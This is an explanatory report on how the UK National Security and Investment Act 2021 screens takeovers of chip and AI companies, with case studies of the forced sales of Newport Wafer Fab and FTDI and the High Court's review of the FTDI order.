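# The UK National Security and Investment Act 2021 and the screening of chip and AI company takeovers

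## How the Act screens a takeover

The *National Security and Investment Act 2021* (the Act) lets UK ministers screen purchases of companies and assets on national security grounds. They can attach conditions to a purchase, block it, or make the buyer sell what it has already bought. The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2021 and came into force on 4 January 2022. Since then, buyers of companies in 17 listed sectors have needed approval before completing the purchase. The sectors include AI, computing hardware, and advanced materials, a category that includes semiconductors.

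Before 2022 ministers relied on the Enterprise Act 2002, the country's merger control law. The law firm Lewis Silkin, in *Cabinet Office publishes report on the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2024), calls those powers narrower than the 2021 Act's. They applied when two businesses merged, and mostly only if the merger passed a turnover or market share test. A small company with one important technology could fall below the test, and the sale of a patent on its own was generally not covered. Nobody had to tell the government about a deal in advance. Replacing these powers took several years. According to the government's *Report on the National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition)*, a Green Paper led to a White Paper in July 2018, and ministers consulted in November 2020 on which activities within the 17 sectors the new duty to notify should cover.

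The Investment Security Unit runs the screening and advises the minister. It began in the business department, where the business secretary took the decisions. In February 2023 the government announced that the Unit would move to the Cabinet Office, under the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, as the law firm Burges Salmon reported in *Cabinet Office assumes responsibility for National Security Investment policy*. In the summer of 2026 a new prime minister moved it to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Technology, as the law firm Edwin Coe reported in *Same Watchdog, New Kennel (Again)*. These moves did not change the powers themselves.

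### What counts as a trigger event

The Act applies to trigger events, in which a person gains control of a company or an asset. Under section 8, a buyer gains control of a company when its shareholding rises from 25% or less to more than 25%, from 50% or less to more than 50%, or from below 75% to 75% or more. The same thresholds apply to voting rights. These thresholds follow company law, under which more than a quarter of the votes can block a special resolution, more than half can pass an ordinary one, and three quarters can pass a special one. A buyer also gains control if it acquires voting rights that let it pass or block any class of resolution, whatever their percentage.

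A buyer also gains control of a company under the Act if it becomes able "materially to influence the policy" of the company, with no minimum stake. The government's list of *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022) includes one on a 12.93% holding in Paragraf Limited and one on 24.5% of BT Group, both too small by themselves to cross a percentage threshold. An existing owner can trigger the Act again by raising its stake across another threshold, though a rise from 30% to 45% does not cross one. The final order in *Acquisition of Plessey Semiconductors Limited by Haylo Labs Limited* (2026) concerned a shareholder that went from under 75% to 75% or more.

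Control of an asset means being able to use it, or to direct how others use it, to a greater extent than before. Assets include land, equipment, and ideas or information with economic value; section 7 lists source code, algorithms, designs and trade secrets as examples. In August 2026 a minister made a final order on one such purchase, in which Lace Lithography AS was acquiring patent applications and know-how for a chip-making technique from the University of Birmingham (Cabinet Office, *Acquisition of patent applications and associated know-how for intellectual property*, 2026). The Act can also cover foreign companies and assets if they have a sufficient link to the UK, such as supplying customers there.

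Buyers must notify the government of only some trigger events. A buyer must file and wait for approval before it crosses one of the share or voting thresholds, or gains enough votes to pass or block resolutions, in a company that carries on a listed activity in the UK. Ministers listed those activities in 2021 in the *National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities)* regulations, which have 17 schedules, one per sector. The government plans to redraw them, but in September 2026 the law firm BCLP's *UK Investment Screening* still described the legal framework as unchanged since its enactment.

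Acquiring material influence over a company or buying assets requires no filing in any sector, and neither does buying a whole company outside the 17 sectors where filing can be mandatory. The parties can notify such a deal voluntarily, or not notify and risk the minister calling it in. There were 147 voluntary notifications in the year to March 2026. Burges Salmon's *NSIA 2024/2025 annual report is released* explains that some parties file to protect themselves against a later call-in. The call-in power covers every trigger event in every sector. Ministers must publish a statement of how they expect to use the power, but under section 1 the statement does not limit it.

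The Act applies the same rules to any "person" who gains control, British or foreign. Dan Spacie calls this a "cases, not countries" regime in *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, a 2026 commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI.

### From filing to decision

Take an invented investor that owns 20% of a British chip designer and agrees to buy another 10%. Going from 20% to 30% carries it past the 25% line. The designer's work falls within a listed sector, so the investor must file a mandatory notification before it completes. (If the original 20% already gave it material influence, that earlier purchase was a trigger event as well, though not one it had a duty to notify.)

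The Investment Security Unit first decides whether to accept the notification. It can reject one that leaves out required information, and it rejected 37 in 2025-26, according to the law firm Travers Smith's *NSI Act Annual Report 2026* (2026). The Act requires this decision "as soon as reasonably practicable" but sets no number of days. The average wait for acceptance of a mandatory notification rose to 11 working days, from 7 a year earlier, according to *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026), the law firm Clifford Chance's digest of the official figures.

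Once a notification is accepted, the minister has a review period of 30 working days to either clear the deal or issue a call-in notice. The great majority of buyers receive clearance at this stage. The median call-in on a mandatory notification came 29 working days into the period.

The minister can call in our investor's deal on a reasonable suspicion that the purchase may give rise to a national security risk. A full assessment then begins, with an initial period of 30 working days. The minister can add 45 more if they reasonably believe that a risk has arisen or would arise and have a reason for needing the extra time. Any further extension requires the buyer's written agreement, and the minister must be satisfied on the balance of probabilities that the risk exists. A buyer might well agree, since the minister could otherwise impose an order before the buyer has had time to negotiate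 its terms.

The fixed periods add up to 30 + 30 + 45 = 105 working days, or 21 weeks if there are no bank holidays. The average wait for acceptance brings the total to 116 working days, a little over 23 weeks.

The assessment can take longer than the statutory limit because some days do not count towards it. The minister can issue a notice demanding information or calling a witness, and section 24 excludes the days until the recipient complies or the deadline for complying passes. Clifford Chance reports a median of 122 working days from filing to final order in 2025-26, compared with 99 on the statutory clock. Long cases are a small minority. Travers Smith counts 18 uses of the 45-day period in the year and only three agreed extensions. Of the 18, seven had led to a final order and five to clearance.

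Our investor cannot lawfully complete the deal while it waits for a decision. If a called-in deal did not require notification, or has already been completed, the minister can make an interim order to stop the parties from pre-empting the decision, for instance by handing over chip designs.

### The test for a final order, and the price of ignoring the Act

An assessment ends with either a final notification, meaning the government will take no further action, or a final order. To make a final order under section 26, the minister must be satisfied, on the balance of probabilities, that a trigger event has taken place or is in prospect, and that a risk to national security has arisen or would arise from it. The minister must also reasonably consider the order's terms necessary and proportionate to prevent, remedy or mitigate that risk.

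The minister must find it more likely than not that a risk to national security exists, which is much easier than finding that harm is more likely than not to follow. The Act also leaves "national security" undefined. Most of the restraint on the minister therefore has to come from the requirement to act proportionately and the duty to consider the parties' defence.

An order can require people to do or not do particular things, and can appoint someone to supervise them. For example, it can require a company to keep production in Britain, or require divestment, the compulsory sale of shares or assets already bought. The government must publish a notice of each final order with a summary of its reasons, but may leave out material that is commercially sensitive or would damage national security. A party normally has 28 days to challenge the decision in court.

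A notifiable purchase completed without approval is void under section 13, which means it has no legal effect. The investor also commits an offence unless it has a reasonable excuse, and the maximum sentence is five years in prison. Instead of a prosecution, the minister can impose a financial penalty of up to £10 million or 5% of the business's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Breaching an interim or final order carries the same maximums, and the minister can add a daily penalty of up to £200,000 or 0.1% of turnover, whichever is higher. Withholding information or giving false information can lead to up to two years in prison or a fixed penalty of up to £30,000.

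Anyone materially affected by a purchase being void can apply to have it validated retrospectively, and if the minister grants the application, the law treats the purchase as approved. The government received 42 applications in 2025-26. Clifford Chance notes that in the same year the Investment Security Unit's market monitoring found 42 potential offences of completing without approval, and that the government fined nobody and instead asked the parties for assurances that they would not do it again. So far the penalties have mattered as a threat. Validation is not automatic, though, and two of the year's nine final orders arose from applications for it.

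### The look-back rule

Ministers can also call in a deal after it has completed. Under section 2, they must do so within six months of the government becoming aware of the trigger event and within five years of the event itself. The five-year limit does not apply to a notifiable purchase completed without approval, so a buyer cannot avoid review by failing to notify the government and waiting five years. If false or misleading information materially affected an earlier decision, the minister can reopen it within six months of discovering this.

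The Act also applies to trigger events from before it came into force on 4 January 2022, going back to 12 November 2020, the day after ministers introduced the bill. This stopped buyers from rushing deals through while Parliament debated the bill. If the government already knew of such a deal when the Act came into force, it had six months from that date to call it in. If it learned of the deal later, it has six months from learning of it, subject to the five-year limit. For these deals, the five years run from 4 January 2022, whatever the date of the deal, and end in early January 2027.

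Both forced sales of chip companies involved deals from this period. Newport Wafer Fab, a chip factory in south Wales, was bought in 2021. In the case of the chip company FTDI, the courts had to consider when the government became "aware" of the deal.

### How often ministers use the powers

In the year to 31 March 2026, the government received 1,324 notifications, 16% more than the year before, according to the Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026), the press release accompanying the official annual report. It reviewed 1,220 notified deals and called in 54 of them, or 4.4%. It also called in six deals that nobody had notified, for a total of 60. Nine final orders followed, eight imposing conditions and one prohibiting a deal.

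The table shows that year alongside the previous three. The earlier call-in and order figures come from Mondaq's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* and Travers Smith, and the count of prohibitions comes from Spacie's RUSI commentary.

| Year (April to March) | Notifications received | Call-ins | Final orders | Of which prohibitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022-23 | 865 | 65 | 15 | 5 |
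| 2023-24 | 906 | 41 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024-25 | 1,143 | 56 | 17 | 1 |
| 2025-26 | 1,324 | 60 | 9 | 1 |

There are too few final orders, and their number varies too much from year to year, to show a trend. The share of notified deals that ministers call in has been steadier, at 4.4%, 4.5% and 4.4% over the last three years. That share should have fallen if filings had grown only because cautious lawyers were notifying harmless deals. However, a call-in means only that ministers suspect a risk. Only five of the nine final orders in 2025-26 began with a notified deal, or about one order for every 244 notified deals reviewed.

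Acquirers with links to the UK featured in 52% of the 2025-26 call-ins, those with links to China in 30% and those with links to the United States in 23%. The figures overlap because a deal can have several acquirers and an acquirer can have several origins. Two years earlier, acquirers with links to China featured in 41% of call-ins and those with links to the UK in 39%.

The Act applies to buyers of any nationality, but nationality plainly affects the assessment of risk. Chinese-linked filings are called in far more often than British-linked ones, a difference these percentages hide. The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys put Chinese-linked acquirers at only around 1-2% of the 1,242 accepted notifications in 2025-26, and British-linked acquirers at 72%. That means there were between 12 and 25 Chinese-linked filings, compared with about 18 Chinese-linked call-ins. Even if all six of the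 called-in deals that had not been notified had Chinese-linked buyers, roughly half or more of the Chinese-linked filings were called in. British-linked buyers had about 31 call-ins and nearly 900 filings, a rate of between 3% and 4%.

The gap between Chinese-linked and British-linked deals nearly disappears once ministers call them in. Going by Travers Smith's percentages, ministers cleared about 14 Chinese-linked deals after a full assessment and made final orders on three, while they cleared about 25 British-linked deals and made final orders on five. These figures are imperfect evidence of even treatment, because buyers who expect a refusal may never sign a deal. The year's only prohibition stopped a Chinese-backed buyer from acquiring assets of Versarien, a British graphene company. Asset purchases carry no duty to notify.

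Defence accounted for the most call-ins, at 47%, but five of the nine final orders involved advanced materials, a sector that for now also includes semiconductors.

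## The forced sale of Newport Wafer Fab

Newport Wafer Fab, on a 28-acre site in south Wales, is Britain's largest chip factory. It can make more than 30,000 silicon wafers a month, each 200mm across, according to Semiconductor Today's *Vishay completes acquisition of Nexperia's Newport Wafer Fab following UK Government approval* (2024). It mainly makes power chips for cars, which switch and regulate electric current. Its chips also go into kettles, hairdryers and phone chargers, according to *Labour urges end to dither and delay over Newport Wafer Fab*, published by the Institution of Engineering and Technology.

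The factory's equipment could not have made advanced AI processors. In 2022 the smallest circuitry in wide production measured about 5 nanometres. The Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee's *The semiconductor industry in the UK* (2022) reported that no British fab could go below 28 nanometres and that most worked above 180. The security argument over Newport concerned compound semiconductors, such as silicon carbide, which combine two or more elements. They handle more power and heat than silicon and suit high-speed communications. The committee noted that China's five-year plan for 2021-25 had singled them out as a field China could lead.

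The buyer, Nexperia, is headquartered in the Netherlands and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. Nexperia was a customer of the fab before buying it. Semiconductor Today reports that it became the second-largest shareholder in 2019, while the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Reflections on the UK Government's Decision to Unwind Nexperia's Acquisition* dates its 14% stake and two board seats to March 2021. Nexperia bought the other 86% on 5 July 2021 for a reported £63 million. The Act was not yet in force, but its look-back rule covered the purchase.

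### Sixteen months to an order

Some MPs objected before the deal closed. In May 2021 Tom Tugendhat, chair of the Commons Foreign Affairs Committee, wrote to the business secretary to ask why his department had advised that it would not call the takeover in (letter published with the reply in Kwarteng, 2021). On 7 July, two days after the purchase, the prime minister, Boris Johnson, told MPs that he had asked the National Security Adviser, Sir Stephen Lovegrove, to review it. The trade magazine Compound Semiconductor reported Johnson as saying that the government had to judge whether the factory's products were "of real intellectual property value and interest to China" (*UK concerns about Chinese takeover of Newport Wafer Fab*).

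A week later Tugendhat's committee published its first report on the case, which described the takeover as the sale of a prized asset to a strategic competitor during a global chip shortage and urged ministers to call it in. The passage is reprinted in the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Government response to the Committee's Third Report* (2021). Ministers declined, and Amanda Solloway, a business minister, told the Commons the government had the power to intervene in takeovers on national security grounds but did not think it appropriate here, according to ITV News' *UK Government again refuses to intervene in Chinese takeover*.

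Her answer is hard to reconcile with what Grant Shapps, by then business secretary, told MPs in November 2022. He said he understood that ministers had lacked any power to block the sale in 2021 (House of Commons, *Newport Wafer Fab*, 2022). Morrison Foerster's lawyers think the older Enterprise Act would probably have allowed an intervention, provided the competition authority had jurisdiction over the merger. If they are right, the government could have acted before Nexperia had spent much on the plant.

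The adviser's review went on for months without a public result. In a letter of 17 December, *Newport Wafer Fab*, Lovegrove (2021) told Tugendhat only that the government was still considering the case. Accounts of the review in spring 2022 conflicted. The commentary site Reaction relayed a Politico report that Lovegrove had found too little concern to justify blocking the deal. The Independent's *Security review finds no grounds to block Chinese takeover* reported the same finding and added that the decision still lay with Kwarteng. But the Foreign Affairs Committee's follow-up report of 5 April, *Sovereignty for sale* (2022), concluded that the review had never started. In November, Lord Callanan, a business minister, confirmed in the Lords that the review had taken place and that the business secretary had weighed it in reaching his decision, but did not say what it had concluded (Hansard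 (2022)).

In April 2022, members of the US Congress asked President Biden to raise the deal with the British government. Kwarteng called it in on 25 May, about six weeks before his time to do so ran out. In July he extended the assessment by 45 working days, to 5 September, and further delays followed, according to Silicon UK's *UK Approves Newport Wafer Fab Sale To US Vishay Intertechnology*. Shapps, the third business secretary that year, made the final order on 16 November. It required Nexperia to sell at least 86% of the company, which would have let it keep its original 14%.

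### The two risks in the order

*Publication of notice of Final Order* (2022), from BEIS, then the business department, is less than a page long. It first cites the technology and know-how that could come from a "potential reintroduction" of compound semiconductor work at Newport, and the possibility that this work could undermine British capabilities.

Nobody was doing such work in volume there. Shapps told MPs that the plant made wafers only for Nexperia and that most of them were exported. Toni Versluijs, who ran Nexperia's British business, had said in the Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee's *Oral evidence* (2022) that Nexperia shipped its British wafers mainly to the Philippines to be cut and packaged. He also denied that Nexperia had closed an open-access compound fab, a factory that makes other companies' designs. He said one had been planned but had never existed.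 Nexperia had given the previous owner an option to start one in an empty building on the site, but nearly a year later the project still lacked funding and a viable business plan.

The notice's first concern was about a future use of the site, but it was plausible. Rockley Photonics, which designs chips that work with light, had a development contract with the fab and had installed part of a production line there. According to Compound Semiconductor's *UK semiconductor inquiry*, Rockley's chief executive, Andrew Rickman, told the committee that the new owner did not want Rockley to manufacture at Newport, and that volume production would go to an American factory instead. Nexperia honoured the development contract, but the episode shows that Newport could host specialised work for outside companies and that its owner could turn that work away. The notice does not specify how British capabilities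 might suffer. Nexperia might have learned to make compound chips in Wales and passed the knowledge to its parent, or it might have kept the largest fab in the country closed to British designers.

The second risk came from the site's location in South Wales, where a cluster of compound semiconductor companies and university groups has 2,390 staff and £500 million in annual sales, by the industry's own figures. According to the notice, the location could make the cluster's expertise easier to access, and links with the site might prevent the cluster from taking part in future projects relevant to national security.

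This fits the plant as it was in 2022 rather better, because it does not depend on what the plant made. Engineers change employers, and different companies do research with the same universities. When an MP asked Versluijs what British taxpayers gained from having Nexperia in the country, he named jobs, spin-off companies and co-operation with academia. Know-how can also spread through the last two. The evidence is weak because the notice identifies no attempt to obtain anything and no project that the cluster had lost. Shapps refused to publish the assessment behind it.

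Chinese ownership of a factory making silicon power chips was evidently not enough by itself to prompt a forced sale. Nexperia kept its older British plant near Manchester, which employed about 1,000 people, and Shapps told the local MP that there "should not be a read-across". The order also did not adopt the Foreign Affairs Committee's argument about the chip shortage, and Callanan told the Lords that the decision had nothing to do with industrial policy. Most of the wafers went abroad, so a change of owner would have done little for British supply.

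### Nexperia's objections and the government's case

Nexperia (2022) said on the day of the order that two earlier reviews, by the business department and the National Security Adviser, had found no substantive reason to block the purchase. It said it had rescued a company short of investment, repaid the company's taxpayer loans and agreed to spend more than £80 million on equipment. It warned that the order put the jobs of the more than 500 people at Newport at risk and could cost taxpayers over £100 million. It also complained that none of the three business secretaries had answered its requests to talk, and that nobody from the government had visited the site. Ruth Jones, the Labour MP for Newport West, made much the same case in the Commons.

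The earlier reviews suggest that informed people inside government looked at the same plant and the same buyer and saw no need for a forced sale. But "cleared" is too strong a word, because neither review was an assessment under the Act or bound the minister who later carried one out. Shapps gave MPs a thin reply about the missing visit. He said he thought he had read a report of a visit by a former minister, but that former minister had just told the House that he went there more than five years earlier, well before Nexperia took over. Shapps also said that the quasi-judicial process gave him less freedom to meet the company than his critics supposed.

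Nexperia's best argument is that it had offered remedies short of a sale. It offered to stay out of the compound semiconductor work that worried the government, and to give the government direct control and participation in the management of the site. A forced sale had to be necessary and proportionate, and a binding promise not to do compound semiconductor work would have met the first risk almost exactly. Nexperia says officials never discussed the offer with it. If so, the government missed a chance to find out whether such remedies would have been enough.

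A defender of the order would answer that officials would have had to police the promise for as long as Nexperia owned the factory, perhaps for decades. The promise would also have done nothing about the second risk, because the plant would still have been in the middle of the cluster. Officials could inspect the building for new machines, but they could hardly monitor what engineers learned from their neighbours, and no later order could bring back know-how that had gone abroad. On this view, the low output of compound chips in 2022 was a reason to act early, before there was much to lose. This argument is probably right if the secret assessment gave solid grounds for thinking that Wingtech would pass on what Nexperia learned. Without those grounds, it would justify removing a Chinese owner from almost any business near a technology cluster.

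Lord Fox, a Liberal Democrat peer, asked in the Lords whether the government had changed its view of the factory or its view of China. Callanan replied that ministers had considered all the relevant factors. When another peer raised the subject again, Callanan denied any change of policy. Lawyers at Morrison Foerster saw no consensus inside government on whether the deal was a threat, and concluded that the meaning of "national security" can shift with politics during a case.

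Nexperia said it would challenge the order, and a year later it was still doing so. No judgment had followed by July 2025, when the High Court ruled on the FTDI case. Only one challenge had been decided before that, according to CMS's *UK High Court rejects second challenge under UK investment screening regime*, and Ashurst's *High Court rejects second judicial review challenge of NSIA final order* identifies it as a claim by the investment company LetterOne. Nexperia may have dropped or settled its case, but how the challenge ended is unclear.

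### The sale to Vishay

On 8 November 2023 Nexperia agreed to sell the whole business, including the 14% it could have kept, to the American chip company Vishay for $177 million in cash. Nexperia's finance chief, quoted by the industry association SEMI, said the broker had run a competitive worldwide process with a range of qualified buyers. Nexperia (2023) called the order wrongful and said the site needed clarity about its future "to avoid further losses".

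The price was £142 million, according to BBC News' *£51m investment in semiconductor plant*. That is £79 million more than the reported 2021 price of £63 million, but the difference was not profit. In July 2022 Versluijs told MPs that Nexperia had invested £160 million in Britain over 15 months, split equally between Newport and Manchester. Newport's £80 million share is slightly more than the difference between the two prices, although Nexperia may not have spent all of it by then, since it later referred to spending it had "agreed" to. The loans it repaid and the losses it ran up while it looked for a buyer added to its costs. It is also unclear whether the £63 million included debts that Nexperia took on with the company. Nexperia may well have lost money on Newport, but the public figures are not enough to confirm this.

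Vishay's purchase was also a trigger event and led to its own final order, which took effect on 29 February 2024. The Cabinet Office's *Acquisition of Neptune 6 Ltd by Siliconix Inc* (2024), named after the holding company and Vishay's subsidiary, requires only that Vishay inform the minister before it completes any sale, transfer, lease or licence that would let a third party use any part of the site. Vishay does not need consent, but the warning gives ministers time to call in such a deal. The stated risk was that outsiders might gain access to sensitive information about compound semiconductors at Newport, including their "dual use" (civilian and military) applications. Vishay completed the purchase on 5 March 2024.

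Vishay planned to make silicon carbide power chips at the factory and do research with universities in the cluster, the same work that the government had feared under Nexperia. In its first year as owner, it announced £51 million of spending, including £5 million from the Welsh government, as the first phase of a planned £1 billion, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Vishay to invest 51 million in recently acquired Newport Wafer Fab*. A £250 million plan for silicon carbide production followed in March 2025, with support from a government fund for the car industry. The Chancellor of the Exchequer, Rachel Reeves, visited the plant to welcome the plan, as reported in Semiconductor Today's *UK welcomes Vishay's planned £250m investment in Newport Wafer Fab* (2025).

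This is consistent if the danger lay in who would hold the knowledge. Ministers wanted compound semiconductor work in Wales, done by an owner they trusted. The two orders are unusually easy to compare because the site and the technology were the same and only the buyer differed. One order required the buyer to sell, and the other requires the buyer to give notice before letting anyone else in.

Newport kept its workforce after the change of owner. It had 480 employees in March 2025, and the £250 million plan was to add 110 jobs, according to eeNews Europe's *UK confirms £250m Vishay Newport fab investment*. People who had hoped for an open-access fab did not get one, because Vishay bought the plant to make its own products.

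It is uncertain how much of its silicon carbide plan Vishay had carried out by late 2026. The market has become harder to predict. In November 2026 a competitor, Onsemi, abandoned a silicon carbide expansion in the Czech Republic worth up to $2 billion, citing changes in the market and the project's economics, according to Compound Semiconductor's *Onsemi ends Czech SiC expansion project*. Vishay also has a new project elsewhere, for which the European Commission approved €214 million in German state aid in July, according to Compound Semiconductor's *EU approves €353m for Element 3-5 SiC facility*.

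### The Dutch intervention at Nexperia

Nexperia's home government later moved against its Chinese management. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked a 1952 law on the availability of goods, which let him block or reverse company decisions. He cited serious management failings at Nexperia and a danger that Europe would lose know-how and production capacity. In October a company court in Amsterdam suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, the founder of Wingtech. China restricted exports of the chips that Nexperia finishes there, and carmakers in several countries ran short. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November 2025, but the court's measures stayed in place, and in February 2026 the court ordered an investigation of Nexperia.

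The Dutch action gives some support to the British worry about Wingtech. It also makes Nexperia's offer of shared management at Newport look less reassuring, since the trouble arose at head office, above the level of any one factory. But it does not prove that Shapps was right in 2022. The Dutch minister acted three years later and on different evidence. He was worried about how a whole company was run and about the supply of ordinary chips, while the British order was about compound semiconductors and one cluster in Wales.

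## The forced sale of FTDI and the limits of court review

Future Technology Devices International (FTDI) is the other chip company that ministers made a Chinese-backed owner sell. Fred Dart founded it in 1992 and registered it in Glasgow. FTDI designs USB chips but has no factory, so it pays plants in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States to make them. Its managers and researchers have worked in Singapore since the early 2010s. The company is best known for bridge chips, which let equipment without a USB connection, such as an industrial controller, exchange data with a computer's USB port. It has around 20% of the world market for them, according to Caixin's *Chinese Consortium Forced to Sell U.K. Chipmaker FTDI in National Security Crackdown* (2026).

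On 7 December 2021, four weeks before the Act came into force, FTDI Holding, a British company that existed only to make this purchase, bought 80.2% of FTDI for about $414 million. A Dart family trust kept the other 19.8%. The founders wanted to diversify their assets, and Barclays had marketed FTDI internationally. Five Chinese funds owned FTDI Holding through two intermediate companies, and JAC Capital, a Chinese state-backed private equity firm, managed all five.

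FTDI Holding later challenged the order to sell. Its case depended partly on which official knew what, and when, so the High Court's judgment in *FTDI Holding Limited, R (on the application of) v Chancellor* (25 July 2025) describes how officials screened the deal internally.

### The wrong deal

In August 2022 an official in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport emailed the Investment Security Unit to say that Electric Connector Technology, a Shenzhen company, was buying FTDI or had already bought it. He said he was fairly sure the deal needed a mandatory notification. The Unit opened a case and assigned it to a caseworker.

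She looked FTDI up at Companies House, the public company register. The entry listed FTDI Holding as the owner of 75% or more of the shares, with a notification date of 7 December 2021, and five directors who had all joined that day. She recorded this in the Unit's case file. A colleague in the culture department who read Mandarin found Chinese news reports of the purchase of an 80.2% stake for $414 million and sent her one.

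The officials now had nearly all the facts of the 2021 purchase, but they were focused on Electric Connector. In November 2022 the Unit sent FTDI formal questions about that company's investment. FTDI replied that its shareholders were in talks with Electric Connector, and two weeks later it said the talks had failed. In December it sent board minutes confirming this, and the Unit closed the case.

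Electric Connector did in fact have money in FTDI already. It had put up 99.8% of the capital of one of JAC Capital's five funds, according to a stock exchange filing, Electric Connector Technology's (电连技术) *关于参与投资设立的合伙企业对外投资进展公告* (2026). The holdings in the filing give it an indirect interest of about 17% in FTDI. The officials had found a real Chinese investor, but were asking about a purchase that never took place. (The filing dates the original deal's completion to 11 February 2022, after the Act came into force. The court used the December date, which matches the company register.)

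On 23 May 2023 the Unit's director learned that FTDI Holding might have bought FTDI. Three more rounds of questions followed. On 20 November the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, Oliver Dowden, accepted the Unit's advice to call the deal in. The Unit emailed the call-in notice on 22 November, the last permitted day if the six-month period for calling in the deal ran from 23 May.

### What starts the six-month clock

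FTDI Holding argued that officials knew in 2022 about its purchase, which would have made the notice months late. The government argued that only Dowden's knowledge counted because he had taken the decision himself, so the time limit began when he first heard of the purchase on 20 November 2023, shortly before the notice.

Mr Justice Butcher, who wrote the judgment, rejected the government's interpretation. He reasoned that the six months cannot depend on who eventually takes the decision, because ministers change and some cases never reach a decision. The Act also uses "Secretary of State" for whoever demands information from companies and receives their notifications, and no minister handles all of that personally. In July 2023, four months before Dowden heard of the purchase, the Unit had told FTDI in letters that the Secretary of State was aware of it. The six months therefore depend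 on what the Unit knows, and a caseworker's knowledge can be enough. What officials in other departments know does not count until they tell the Unit.

FTDI Holding won most of that argument but still lost on timing because of how the court defined "aware". Butcher held that the Unit becomes aware of a trigger event only when it knows that the event has happened and recognises that the purchase may need investigating under the Act. Officials will know of many trigger events that raise no security question, because so many ordinary purchases qualify. If knowing of the event were enough to start the time limit, it could expire before anyone realised that there was something to investigate.

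The judges had let the company's barrister cross-examine the caseworker and her colleague. This is rare in judicial review, where a court normally rules on whether a decision was lawful and does not settle disputed facts. The judges accepted that the caseworker had not realised that FTDI Holding gained control in December 2021. Nobody in the Unit had thought of that purchase as falling under the Act.

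This reading fits the purpose of the Act, but it is generous to the government. A buyer can disclose its purchase in the public register, and officials can copy the entry into a file on the company, without starting the six-month period. Officials who read their own files carelessly therefore have longer to act. An owner's only other protection is the five-year limit. An owner who wants the six months to start would do better to write to the Unit and describe the deal as a possible trigger event.

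FTDI Holding also objected, unsuccessfully, that the Unit had emailed the notice only to FTDI, which forwarded it a day too late. If an acquirer has not provided or published an email address, the rules let the minister use any address that he reasonably believes will reach the acquirer, and the notice counts from when the Unit sends it.

### A change of risk

The Unit first told the companies its concerns on 23 May 2024, six months into the assessment. It was worried that semiconductor technology developed in Britain might go to China and be used there against UK national security. FTDI and FTDI Holding replied in July and proposed safeguards.

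After officials from several departments met on 30 July, the Unit had an additional concern. It wrote to the companies again at the end of August, repeating the point about technology transfer and adding that the ownership of FTDI and its control by JAC Capital offered a way to disrupt critical national infrastructure that used FTDI products. It did not name any such infrastructure, but sent the companies a link to a government page covering 13 broad sectors.

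On 11 October the companies answered that they could find no British infrastructure that relied on FTDI's products. They said FTDI had very few British customers, did not control where its chips ended up and could not manipulate them after sale. They added that its market share was not significant and that other suppliers sold similar chips at similar prices.

The open judgment does not explain how a USB chip might disrupt a power station or a water company. Software is one possible route, because a company that supplies software for a chip may be able to affect the chip long after selling it. That would weaken FTDI's claim that it lost all control at the point of sale. In its first questions to FTDI, in 2022, the Unit asked whether customers could stop depending on the company's software and whether FTDI used updates to protect its designs. The software explanation is a guess based on those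 questions, and the companies had to answer without knowing whether it was right.

Senior officials had met on 2 October, before that answer arrived, and broadly agreed to recommend a full sale. The Treasury dissented, but the judges did not record its reasons. The final advice of 29 October did summarise and analyse what the companies had said.

That advice justified the sale only by the risk to infrastructure. On technology transfer, the Unit advised that a final order "would be neither necessary nor proportionate". FTDI's research had left Britain a decade earlier, which may have mattered. Pat McFadden, by then the minister, read the papers, met officials and signed the order on 5 November 2024. Despite the advice, the order listed both risks, with technology transfer first, so readers would have assumed that both had led to the forced sale.

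### Why the company lost in court

FTDI Holding filed its claim on 3 December 2024 and asked for interim relief, a temporary measure that protects a claimant until the full hearing. Two judges heard the request in January 2025 and refused it, but ordered the full case to be heard quickly. This was the first time a court had considered interim relief under the Act, according to the barristers' chambers Brick Court in *Divisional Court considers interim relief for first time* (2025).

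The full hearing lasted four days in May, and part of it took place without the company or its lawyers. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, a court can consider evidence that one side never sees if disclosing it would damage national security. Security-cleared lawyers called special advocates represented the company's interests in the closed sessions. The judges then wrote a secret judgment alongside the public one, so outsiders can follow their legal reasoning but cannot check how strong the evidence of risk was.

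FTDI Holding complained that the process had been unfair because the Unit had not told it which infrastructure was in danger, how, or why its proposed safeguards would not work. The court held that the company knew enough to instruct its lawyers properly, and cited the reply of 11 October as proof. The reply is rather weak proof, because the companies were answering a general allegation with a general denial, and in the same letter they asked for the gist of any particular concern. But the judges had read the closed material, and they held that security did not allow fuller disclosure. The company also had to show that the procedure was actually unfair, not just describe a better one.

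Its complaint about the lack of reasons succeeded in principle. Section 28 requires a final order to state the reasons for it. The minister may leave sensitive reasons out of the copies that the parties receive, but the original must contain them. The government had broken the law because the original contained no more than the copies, and Butcher called the relevant paragraphs "largely formulaic, uninformative and by no means comprehensive".

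Butcher still let the order stand, holding that Parliament had not intended every failure to comply with section 28 to invalidate an order. McFadden's reasons were in the advice he had read, and an email from the day he signed the order recorded how he had reached his decision. The ruling is partly reasonable, since quashing the order would probably have led only to a better-drafted one. But the duty to give reasons exists so that the people affected can understand a decision, and this order gave a misleading account of it. If a breach has no consequence, ministers have little incentive to write fuller reasons.

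FTDI Holding's remaining arguments concerned its right to property under the European Convention on Human Rights. It accepted that national security was an important enough aim, but argued that a sale would not serve that aim, that a less intrusive measure would have worked, and that the order did not strike a fair balance. Butcher had "a great deal of sympathy" with the view that the order took the company's property away, but thought the result would be the same either way. He found that removing an owner plainly reduces any risk that owner poses. He took into account that the company had bought FTDI lawfully before the Act was in force, but decided that the seriousness of the risk outweighed this.

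The company's best argument was that less intrusive measures would have been enough. Butcher accepted that conditions on FTDI's management, with checks to enforce them, would have reduced the risk. But the legal question was whether they would have achieved the minister's desired level of protection as well as a sale, and the minister had concluded that only a sale could achieve it. The court gave that assessment a high degree of respect and, as far as it felt able to judge, agreed with it.

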